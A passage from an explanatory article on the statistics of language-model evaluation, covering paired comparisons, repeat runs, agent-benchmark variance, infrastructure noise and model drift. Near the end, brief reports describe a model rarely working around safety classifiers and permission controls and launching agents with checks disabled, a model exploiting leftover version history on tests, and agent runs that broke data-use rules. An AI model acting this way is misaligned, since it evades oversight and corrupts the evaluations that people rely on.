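The correction needs at least about 50 groups, according to a rule of thumb from econometrics that Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) cite in *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values. They add that studies that compare 11 to 20 models and treat each model as a group can report a false difference 8% to 12% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

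### Comparing two models on the same questions

Most evaluations are meant to show which model is better. If both models answer the same questions, the evaluator can subtract their scores question by question and calculate the standard error of the differences. This is a paired comparison. A hard question lowers both scores, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out:

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - \frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(p_A, p_B)}{N}$$

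The covariance is large when the two models tend to score low on the same questions. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, reports that they usually do, with correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' question scores on popular benchmarks.

Suppose a second model takes the 200-question test and is five points better on every question, with chances of 0.95 and 0.35. These are the standard errors of the measured gap:

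| | One answer per question | Four answers per question |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the two scores as unrelated | 4.8 points | 3.5 points |
| Pairing the questions | 3.8 | 1.9 |

The five-point lead is clear, at 2.6 standard errors, only when pairing and repeats are combined. This example is the best case for pairing, because the lead is the same on every question and the between-question variance cancels. Wang's measurements suggest that real comparisons come fairly close to this. In paired comparisons of models on many benchmarks, the within-question noise was typically larger than the remaining between-question noise. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models need to be 11 points apart to differ significantly without pairing or repeats, but only two to four points apart with both.

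Pairing also prevents false alarms. In *LLM regression testing*, a software company's blog post, Arnob (2026) ran the open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B ten times on the same 150 mathematics problems at temperature 0.7, through a hosted service. Scores ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%. Ten of the 45 possible pairs of runs differed by at least three points, so a rule that flags any difference that large would count them as changes in the model. A paired test flagged none of them.

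Miller also turns the variance formula round to show how many questions a comparison needs:

$$N = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the smallest gap worth detecting, $\omega^2$ is the between-question variance of the gap, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the two models' average within-question variances. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84.

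Assuming no within-question variance and $\omega^2 = 1/9$, Miller calculates that detecting a three-point gap takes 969 questions, and suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. The 1/9 is an arithmetic error. Miller assumes two models with variances of 1/12 and a covariance of 1/24, which give $\omega^2 = 1/12 + 1/12 - 2/24 = 1/12$ and reduce the requirement to about 727 questions. The same error affects an example with 198 questions and a within-question variance of 1/6 for each model. Miller calculates that going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. With $\omega^2 = 1/12$, it falls from 12.9 to 6.8.

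### Choosing the number of repeats under a fixed budget

Repeats cost money that could often pay for more questions. If an evaluator can afford 800 answers and good questions are free, asking 800 questions once each gives a standard error of 1.7 points in the example, compared with 2.5 for asking 200 questions four times each. Under these conditions, asking each question once is always best for generalising to new questions.

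Good questions are rarely free, because someone has to write them, check them and keep them out of training data. Zhou and colleagues give the best number of repeats when a new question costs $c_q$ and one answer costs $c_a$:

$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{E}[p(1-p)]}{\mathrm{Var}(p)} \times \frac{c_q}{c_a}}$$

In the 200-question example, the variance ratio is $0.15/0.09$, or 1.67. If a question costs ten times as much as an answer, the formula gives about four repeats.

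On real programming problems, Zhou and colleagues found a ratio of only about 0.28, which gives fewer than two repeats at the same prices. Most problems were too easy or too hard for variation to matter, and about 80% gave the same result in all five runs. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the typical model and 23% for the most variable one, compared with 39% in the 200-question example. But most of the models ran at temperature 0.3, and repeats probably help more at the higher temperatures that providers now impose.

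Extra answers to each question help more in a paired comparison, where most of the between-question variance cancels out. Between-question variance doesn't matter when reproducing a score on the same questions, so every extra answer helps.

An evaluator can repeat only some of the questions. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) consider 880 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench with five planned runs each, or 4,400 results, and a budget of 1,100 runs. Their method runs every task once and a random 220 of them a second time. The evaluator needs these second runs to estimate how often runs of the same task disagree. If few of the 220 pairs disagree, the remaining runs would probably have agreed too, which justifies a narrower interval around the score that all 4,400 runs would have produced. In 15 of 16 model configurations, the intervals were narrower on average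 than those from 1,100 runs chosen at random, with a median reduction of 30.6%. They cover only the planned runs on these tasks, not new tasks.

Repeating an identical prompt also misses any variation caused by the prompt's wording. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compares ways of dividing a fixed number of API calls on MMLU. With three repeats of the same prompt per question, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 91% and 93% of the time at the two smallest budgets. A design that could also vary the prompt reached at least 97%. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) recommends at least three phrasings of each question, then as many questions as the budget allows, without repeating any phrasing.

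Didenko and colleagues cite two results that suggest repeated sampling has limited benefit. In one, GPT-4 reached 60.9% agreement when it was sampled six times, and 62.5% at the same cost when some of the calls changed the order of the options. In the other, going from one repeat to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

These results are a good reason to vary the prompt when measuring ability, but not when reproducing someone else's score, because that score was obtained with one particular prompt.

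### Calls made close together

Dividing by $K$ is valid only if the repeats are independent, and answers collected within a few minutes may be affected by the same server conditions. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) sent one physics problem to the same snapshot of GPT-4o ten times every three hours from August to October 2025, at temperature 1. They graded the 6,930 answers from 0 to 1.

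The average grade was 0.632, with no significant trend over the three months. But about 20% of the variation in the ten-answer averages followed daily and weekly rhythms, which alone moved the expected grade by up to 0.139 between peak and trough. An evaluator who sent all the requests on one afternoon could have obtained a precise average that was unrepresentative of the three months.

The finding comes from one problem and one model. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that providers may use cheaper processing at busy times, but they could not observe the servers. By contrast, *Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran GPT-4.1 on a data-analysis task over five days, including a weekend, and found fairly stable average results, although responses came faster at the weekend. Five days is too short to rule out a weekly pattern.

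Spreading the runs over several days takes little extra effort. Suppose that each session shifts the whole score up or down, typically by one point. In the 200-question example with four answers per question, the rerun spread is then 1.7 points if all the runs take place in one session, and 1.5 if each takes place on a different day. When two models are being compared, alternating their requests exposes both to the same conditions. Zhou and colleagues also point out that providers' batch services process requests in an order that the customer can't see. Five runs submitted as one job may all take place within minutes.

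### Small tests and Bayesian alternatives

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve. The approximation can fail badly on small tests. If a model answers all 20 questions on a test correctly, the estimated variance is zero and the 95% interval runs from 100% to 100%.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions to measure how often such intervals contain the true value. The 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer questions. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, also failed, and Miller's clustered and paired formulas failed when there were few questions.

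For independent right-or-wrong questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two simple replacements. The Wilson interval is a standard formula that stays between 0 and 100%. The Bayesian method starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the evaluator believes before the test, and updates it with the results. If every accuracy is equally likely beforehand, then after $S$ correct answers out of $N$ the updated distribution is

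$$\theta \sim \mathrm{Beta}(1+S,\; 1+N-S)$$

where $\theta$ is the true accuracy. For 20 correct answers out of 20, both methods put the lower limit at about 84%, which is far more believable than 100%.

This objection limits Miller's method to tests with many questions. Miller's paper specifies a large number of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that the approximation works with thousands. The limit matters because many current tests are small. The AIME mathematics competition has 15 problems, and MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, has 75 tasks. Repeating the questions does not solve the problem, because 15 problems answered 100 times each are still only 15 draws from the pool.

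*Don't Pass@k* (2025) uses a Bayesian method to handle repeats, estimating each question's success rate from a few trials and combining the estimates into a score with its own uncertainty. The choice of prior matters when there are very few trials. Under a uniform prior, one correct answer gives an estimate of 2/3 and one wrong answer gives 1/3, so a raw score of 60% from a single run becomes 53.3%. The ranking of models stays the same, but the score is no longer comparable with a plain average.

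Hierarchical models reduce this distortion by estimating each question or category partly from data on the others, which statisticians call partial pooling. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) identifies this as the main difference from Miller's method, which corrects the variance after the test but doesn't model the groups. NIST applied a related approach, the generalized linear mixed model, to results from 22 language models and obtained narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than with simple averages. Hierarchical models require more assumptions, though evaluators can check some of them against the data.

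Evaluators can also use a Bayesian model to choose which prompt to repeat next, based on the answers so far. The method in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) does this, and needs fewer samples than repeating every prompt equally often.

### What evaluators do now

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, has Miller's basic calculation built in. An evaluator sets the number of "epochs", which is how many times the model answers each question. Anthropic confirms that Inspect then averages the scores for each question before it calculates the standard error, which avoids the pooling mistake.

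Official guidance now recommends asking each question several times but doesn't specify how many. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to run several trials per question, balance the number against their budget, record it in the test configuration, and report standard errors or intervals. The network has ten members, including the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The document builds on a draft that NIST opened for comment in January 2026 with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

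The number of runs varies between studies. Burkert and colleagues used three runs at the default temperature, Zhou and colleagues five, Li and colleagues six, and Atil and colleagues ten. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of two or three runs. The evaluator uses the pilot to estimate the two variances, then adds more runs only if the within-question variance is large enough to be worth reducing. In their study, two or three runs on half the problems were enough to predict roughly how much repeats would help on the other half.

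## Sixty thousand attempts at software tasks: variation in agent evaluations

A multiple-choice test records one letter per question, while an agent repairing a program may call software tools dozens of times before its work is graded. Each call depends on what the earlier ones returned. To measure how much this affects scores, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's 500 tasks come from issues reported in public Python projects. An agent solves a task if its changes pass the project's automated tests.

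Most papers run each task once and report the result as pass@1, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over the tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran the whole benchmark ten times in each of twelve configurations. They used three models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B with further training on coding tasks) and Devstral-2, a larger coding model from Mistral. They ran each model in two scaffolds, the code that carries out a model's tool calls and returns the results. They wrote one scaffold, nano-agent, themselves, and the other, R2E-Gym, is the one DeepSWE-preview was trained in. They tested each pairing of model and scaffold at the recommended temperature and at zero.

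The table gives the average score over ten runs, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets:

| Model | Temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4% (0.7) | 23.9% (1.4) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4% (1.2) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 31.4% (1.0) | 34.4% (1.5) |
| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 20.4% (1.0) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 63.5% (1.1) | 34.9% (1.5) |
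| Devstral-2 | 0 | 63.8% (1.6) | 35.4% (1.7) |

The gap between the best and worst of ten runs was 2.2 percentage points in the most consistent configuration and 6.0 in the least consistent. The least consistent was Devstral-2 with nano-agent at temperature zero, whose scores ranged from 60.6% to 66.6%. A developer who ran an old and a new version of an agent once each could see a gain of two or three points by chance alone.

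Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the variation between runs on short answers, but it removed none on these software tasks. The standard deviation stayed the same for DeepSWE and rose slightly for the other two models, although ten runs are too few to show that the increase is real.

Setting the temperature to zero also lowered DeepSWE's score by 11 points with nano-agent and 15 with R2E-Gym, but hardly changed Devstral-2's average. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute DeepSWE's better result at temperature 1 to random exploration. With R2E-Gym, DeepSWE beat Qwen3-32B by 10.5 points at the recommended temperatures but trailed it by 3.1 at zero.

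The scaffold affected scores more than temperature or random variation between runs did, so an agent score measures the model and scaffold together. Devstral-2 scored 63.5% with nano-agent and 34.9% with R2E-Gym. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports a smaller effect for a closed model, up to 11% on the same benchmark from changing GPT-5's scaffold.

All three models in the KTH study are open-weight. The researchers ran two of them on their own GPUs and reached Devstral-2 through Mistral's API, so the study applies to closed models only by analogy. The strongest closed models are also much better at these tasks. A table from R&D World (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified. At that level, the standard deviation between runs can't exceed about one point if attempts are independent, because too few tasks have uncertain outcomes. On harder benchmarks, closed models'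 scores have as much room to vary as the scores of these three models had.

### How one word changes an attempt

An agent's attempt is a single growing text that begins with the instructions and the task. The model generates a message that usually contains a tool call, the environment returns a result, and the model processes the whole text before generating the next message. If two attempts differ by one token in the first message, their tool calls may differ too, and different calls can return different results. From then on, the two attempts contain different information about the program as well as different wording.

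Bjarnason and colleagues trace this in two attempts by Qwen3-32B at temperature zero. The task was to add a method to a class called Paginator in Django, a framework for building websites. The attempts matched for 93 tokens. At token 94, the model planned to "search" for the class in one attempt and to "check" the source code in the other. In the first attempt, it then guessed the file's location and searched only there. It reached the right file but put the new method in the wrong place, which caused a syntax error. In the second, it searched the whole directory, examined more of the surrounding code and solved the task.

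One example can't prove that the word "search" caused the failure, since the misplaced edit came later. Attempts normally split early. For DeepSWE with nano-agent, the median position of the first difference was token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature zero. For Devstral-2, it was token 115 at temperature 1 and token 212 at zero. All of these positions are within the first 1% of the attempt, so the split comes later at temperature zero but can still affect almost the whole attempt.

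Most pairs of attempts still end with the same result, because many tasks are either easy or too hard for the agent whichever approach it takes. *AgentLens* (2026) shows this with five runs of GLM-5.1, an open-weight model hosted on the researchers' own servers. The agent passed 15 of 32 test points every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Its overall quality index, on a scale of 0 to 100, had a standard deviation of only 0.94.

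### Agents built on closed models

The closest study of closed models is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026). They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest being GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the API allowed it. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks that require browsing the web and working with files. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service. The researchers used 26 of its airline tasks and excluded the other 24, in which earlier work had found errors.

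The researchers measured outcome consistency by averaging $(2p-1)^2$ over all the tasks, where $p$ is the share of attempts at a task that succeeded. With five attempts, a task contributes 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. Consistency was low for all the models and hadn't reliably improved in the newest ones. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order.

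Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways. The formula may also contribute, because an agent that always fails a task receives a perfect consistency score on it.

*EvoWeb* (2026) measured scores directly through the official APIs. Coding agents received ten successive requests for each of 32 web applications, and each closed model ran the full test three times. The standard deviation of the overall grade was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. A gap of 0.001 between Sonnet and Opus is therefore too small to show which is better. Fable 5 may be less consistent than it appears, since the true standard deviation can easily be several times an estimate from three runs.

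### pass@k and pass^k

A pass@1 of 50% could come from an agent that solves half the tasks every time, or from one that solves every task half the time. Two further statistics distinguish them. pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all $k$ succeed. Suppose an evaluator makes $m$ attempts at a task and $s$ of them succeed. The estimates for that task are:

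$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{m-s}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}} \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{s}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

Here $\binom{a}{b}$ is the number of ways to choose $b$ items from $a$. The benchmark's figures are the averages of these estimates over all its tasks. If a task has six successes in ten attempts and $k$ is 2, the attempts form 45 pairs, of which 6 contain only failures and 15 only successes. The estimate of pass@2 is therefore 39/45, or 87%, and that of pass^2 is 15/45, or 33%. When $k$ is 1, both formulas give the ordinary success rate of 60%.

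Bjarnason and colleagues report these figures at the recommended temperatures:

| Agent | All five succeed (pass^5) | One attempt (pass@1) | At least one of five succeeds (pass@5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2 with nano-agent | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |

If every task were equally hard for DeepSWE, a success rate of 34.4% would give a pass@5 of 88% and a pass^5 of 0.5%. The real figures are much closer together because the tasks differ in difficulty. In a typical set of five attempts at each task, DeepSWE solves 15.5% of the tasks every time, fails 47.1% every time and has mixed results on the remaining 37.4%.

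Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that must be dependable. An agent with a 75% success rate completes three customers' requests in a row only about 42% of the time. The same agent may still suit a programmer who can run the tests and discard bad attempts.

### How many runs it takes to detect two points

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new agent is two points better than an old one on the same tasks. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single run's score and $\Delta$ is the gap to detect, each agent needs

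$$n \ge 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs. At the same 5% and 80% levels as in Miller's example, the $z$ values add up to 2.8. The median $\sigma$ in the KTH study was 1.5 points, so

$$n \ge 2\left(\frac{2.8 \times 1.5}{2}\right)^2 = 8.8$$

which rounds up to nine runs of each agent. On SWE-bench Verified that means 9,000 attempts in all, or about 3.8 billion tokens at the study's average. A one-point gain takes 36 runs of each agent, because halving the gap quadruples the requirement. A five-point gain takes two.

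The formula treats $\sigma$ as known, so an evaluator who plans only two runs has to take it from earlier work. It also assumes that scores follow a bell curve. Eleven of the twelve configurations passed a test for this, although a test on ten runs would miss moderate departures from the curve.

Nine runs show which agent is better on these 500 tasks, but a claim about new tasks also has to allow for between-question variance, as in Miller's formula. Repeated runs reduce the uncertainty in that claim more here than on short programming problems, because a larger share of the variance is within questions. A standard deviation of 1.5 points implies that this share is roughly half for DeepSWE's single-run score with R2E-Gym, compared with about a quarter for the typical model that Zhou and colleagues tested on LeetCode.

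Comparisons on a single task can need far more runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. In their main experiment, they ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times. The models were open-weight, but the researchers used them through hosted services and could not see which build was running, much as with a closed model. They scored each program by AUC, the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 difference between the averages of the best and worst pairings.

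When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka drew three runs from each of two agents that used the same model, the weaker agent came out ahead in 28% to 44% of the draws. They estimate that distinguishing the agents would take between 39 and 113 runs of each. Changing to a larger model had a clearer effect, detectable with about 21 runs of each model, but comparing one run of each would still favour the smaller model 28% of the time.

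*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that one configuration beat another by 0.054 in a single run, with much of the advantage coming from one task. With repeated runs, the lead fell to 0.0035, and its 95% confidence interval included zero.

### Memory, time limits and failed requests

An agent's score depends partly on the capacity of the computer it works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks such as building an operating system kernel. Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own allowance of memory and processing power. Anthropic varied only this allowance and kept the Claude model, scaffold and tasks the same.

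In the strictest configuration, the system shut down any container as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended allowance. Infrastructure errors then ended 5.8% of tasks, compared with 0.5% when there was no limit. The score was six points higher without the limit.

Fewer crashes explain only part of that gain. Tripling the allowance cut the error rate to 2.1% without significantly changing the score, because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut the error rate by another 1.6 percentage points but raised the score by almost four points. With plenty of memory, agents could use methods that had been impossible before. On one statistical task, some models begin by installing a large set of data-science libraries. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, but a model that writes the mathematics from scratch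 can still succeed.

SWE-bench needs less memory, and the effect there was smaller. Anthropic ran 227 SWE-bench problems ten times each, and scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the usual memory. That is about one standard deviation in the KTH study. Averaging ten runs reduces random variation, but not the effect of a memory limit that applies to all ten.

Time limits make the speed of the API part of the test. Suppose an agent has 30 minutes and spends nearly all of it waiting for the model. It can take 90 steps if each response takes 20 seconds, but only 60 if a busy server slows responses to 30 seconds. Anthropic has noticed pass rates changing with the time of day and suspects API latency, but has not measured the effect. A provider can reserve hardware for its own evaluations, which outside evaluators can't easily do. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below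 three points unless the configurations are documented and match.

Requests can also fail. Epoch AI encountered rate limits, truncated responses and timeouts when it ran open-weight models through various hosts, and it calls API provider faults the biggest source of evaluation errors. Agents are more exposed to these faults because they make more requests. If each request has a 0.1% chance of failing and an attempt makes 50 requests, about 5% of attempts will encounter at least one error. Automatic retries remove most of these failures, but a script without them will score each one as a failure by the model.

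Most of the models Rabanser and colleagues tested kept nearly all their accuracy when tool and API faults were injected with a probability of 20%, which seems to contradict this. But the faults they describe reach the agent through its tools, so a model that reads the error message can try again. When the model's own API fails, no model is running to respond, and the evaluator's script has to recover. Rewording the instructions hurt many of the models more than the injected faults did.

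Some evaluators drop tasks that their infrastructure cannot run. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI evaluated o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for this reason. If a model solves 330 of 477 tasks, its score is 69.2%. If it had also attempted the other 23, its score could have been anywhere from 66.0% to 70.6%.

Repeated attempts must also start from a clean environment to be independent. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the version history from earlier attempts. Leftover files can raise a score, and a memory shortage that affects several attempts at once can lower it.

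With closed models, the provider's safeguards can also interrupt an attempt. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers had some prompts refused or passed to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Mythos 5, which has the same capabilities without those safeguards, scored 88.0%. Interruptions probably account for some of the gap, and chance may too.

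### Rare failures and safety thresholds

The right statistic for a safety threshold depends on what happens after a failed attempt. An attacker using a model to break into a computer system can try again after a failure. If DeepSWE's tasks had been attacks and the threshold had been 40%, the model would have been below it on pass@1 (34.4%) but above it on pass@5 (52.9%). A threshold of this kind should specify the number of attempts, and pass@k is the right measure only if the attacker can tell which attempt worked and can tolerate the failures.

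Pass^k is more informative for an agent that handles payments or medical records without supervision, because nobody discards the agent's bad attempts. But pass^k weights all failures equally, so forgetting to issue a refund counts as much as deleting a database.

Rabanser and colleagues therefore score safety separately, as one minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. They exclude it from their overall reliability score so that good performance elsewhere can't hide poor safety. However, rare severe violations and more frequent minor ones can produce the same safety score. An agent that commits a violation of the highest severity (1.0) in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a minor violation (0.25) in 4% of tasks. For safety decisions, evaluators should report the number of severe failures separately.

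Rare failures can also produce high scores. In the flight-delay experiment, ten of 312 runs broke the rules on data use, and those ten included the seven highest scores. The average hardly changed when Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka removed them, but anyone who picked the best-scoring program would have picked one that broke the rules. Evaluators who select the best of several attempts need to check for violations before they compare scores.

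An agent that shows no severe failures in a test can still have a considerable rate of them. If the true rate is $q$, the chance of seeing no severe failures in $n$ independent attempts is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on $q$ of about $3/n$ when $n$ is large. After ten attempts without a severe failure, the rate could still be as high as 26%. After 5,000, the number of attempts in ten runs of SWE-bench Verified, it could be as high as 0.06%. At that rate, an agent would fail severely about 600 times in a million tasks.

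Older industries set much lower limits on failure. Rabanser and colleagues cite the strictest level of an industrial safety standard, which requires a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000. Showing this for an agent by testing alone would take about 300,000 attempts without a failure, five times as many as the KTH study made. The attempts would also have to resemble real use, because a benchmark can't reveal a failure that its tasks give the agent no chance to make.

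Monitoring real use covers more cases than evaluations do. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes rare episodes during internal use in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission controls, and very rare ones in which it launched other agents with permission checks switched off. These occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. If such behaviour occurred in one attempt in 10,000, an evaluator who made 5,000 attempts would have about a 61% chance of never seeing it.

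## When the model behind the name changes: updates, faults and retirement

Repeating a test averages out only the variation that occurs during the runs. Suppose an evaluator runs a benchmark 20 times in one week and gets a mean of 70%, with a rerun error of half a point. A month later, the provider changes something that lowers the model's true score to 66%. An equally careful evaluator who runs the benchmark after the change will get about 66%. Both results are correct, and more runs in the first week would not have brought them closer.

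A model's behavior can change while its API name stays the same. This drift can come from a deliberate update, a change to the serving software or an accident. Once the provider retires the model, nobody outside the company can rerun the evaluation.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known measurement of drift, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on eight tasks at temperature 0.1. In one task, the models had to think step by step and decide whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half of them were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

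GPT-4's answers had also shrunk from an average of 638 characters to about four. The March version worked through possible divisors, but the June version usually skipped the reasoning and answered "No". The June version called 98.7% of the numbers composite and scored about 50% only because half of them were composite. It would have scored close to zero on a test made up entirely of primes.

Chen and colleagues also asked for a yes or no without reasoning. With this prompt, GPT-4 scored 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June, a fall of 8.6 points, compared with 32.9 when the prompt asked for reasoning. So about three-quarters of the original drop seems to come from the June version not following the instruction to reason.

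Critics, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, objected that part of the measured change was in the format of the answers, not the models' ability. On the programming task, Chen and colleagues counted a response as correct only if it ran exactly as written and passed the tests, so a working program with extra formatting around it failed. They report that both models made more formatting mistakes in June. Format also lowered GPT-3.5's March score on the primes, because the model tended to write "No" before reasoning its way to the right conclusion, and this counted as a wrong answer.

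The criticism is right about the model's ability, but it doesn't help anyone trying to reproduce the March score, because the same script gives 51% on the June version whatever the reason for the change.

The two versions were separate snapshots that OpenAI offered side by side. The study therefore shows what happens to an evaluator whose script uses a model name that moves from one snapshot to the next, not that a fixed snapshot changed.

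### Aliases and snapshots

An alias is a model name that the provider can point to a newer model. A snapshot name, such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, refers to one version that the provider says it will not change. An evaluator who has to use an alias should save the model name returned with each response, since it may identify the snapshot used.

A model ID without a date can still refer permanently to one model. `claude-sonnet-4-5` was a second ID for `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows that both stopped working at the same time. From Claude Opus 4.6 onward, Anthropic's model IDs contain no date, so an evaluator has to check the documentation to learn whether an ID is fixed.

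A provider can still change the serving stack behind a fixed snapshot. OpenAI made GPT-5.2 faster without changing its weights, and Anthropic added its watermark to Claude Opus 4.7 more than six months after release.

The rules for requests can change too. In API version 2026-10-21, Anthropic removed temperature, top-p and top-k for every model, including older ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 that had accepted them. According to Anthropic's release notes, version 2.0.0 of its Python library uses this API version by default. An evaluator who updates the library and reruns an old temperature-0 test on Sonnet 4.6 will get an error unless the test uses an earlier API version, even though the model is the same.

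### Three faults in August 2025

Accidents can change a snapshot's answers without anyone intending it. In August and September 2025, some users noticed that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the decline to three overlapping faults in the serving stack:

| Fault | Models | Dates on Anthropic's own API | Share of requests |
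|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix deployed 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Unlikely tokens received high probabilities | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 25–28 August for Opus; until 2 September for Sonnet | Not given |
| The likeliest token sometimes disappeared | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From late August; rolled back 4 September on Haiku and 12 September on Opus | Not given |

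The routing fault sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming feature, prompts of up to a million tokens. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made this far more common. Routing was also "sticky", so follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted.

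Stickiness is bad for agent evaluations because one wrong turn can affect the rest of an attempt. Exposure to the fault also depended on where the evaluator bought access. At its peak, the fault affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Google Cloud. Two laboratories testing the same snapshot on 31 August could have got noticeably different service.

The second fault came from misconfigured Google TPU chips. An answer to an English question might have a Thai word in the middle, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. Willison (2025), a software developer's blog post from the time, mentions an earlier Anthropic report of 56.5 hours of serving bugs on Opus 4 and 4.1, a duration that fits the dates in the table.

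The third fault had a longer history. Claude's probabilities were in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32-bit numbers. Two parts of the calculation could then give different tokens as the most likely, and the most likely token sometimes dropped out. Anthropic discovered this problem in requests at temperature zero in December 2024 and added a workaround. Some earlier requests at temperature zero had therefore not received greedy decoding, although the evaluator's log would have recorded a temperature of zero.

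In August 2025, Anthropic rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing it had solved the underlying problem. The change exposed another bug in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic's checks before release included benchmarks, safety evaluations and trials on small groups of users. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also concedes that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

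As a rough calculation, suppose a misrouted request is 20 percentage points less likely to succeed. The average score then falls by 0.16 points if 0.8% of requests are misrouted, and by 3.2 points if 16% are. In the earlier 200-question example, chance alone typically moved a single run's score by 2.7 points, so the smaller drop would be undetectable and the larger one could easily be mistaken for chance.

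Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and the symptoms differed between platforms. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests on the servers that customers use, and it replaced the approximate method with an exact one. This fix may not have fully restored the old behaviour, since Anthropic warns that the corrected version can include slightly different tokens near the top-p cutoff.

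### Incidents in 2026

Another wave of complaints, in March and April 2026, concerned Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again finds three causes, this time in the product around the model:

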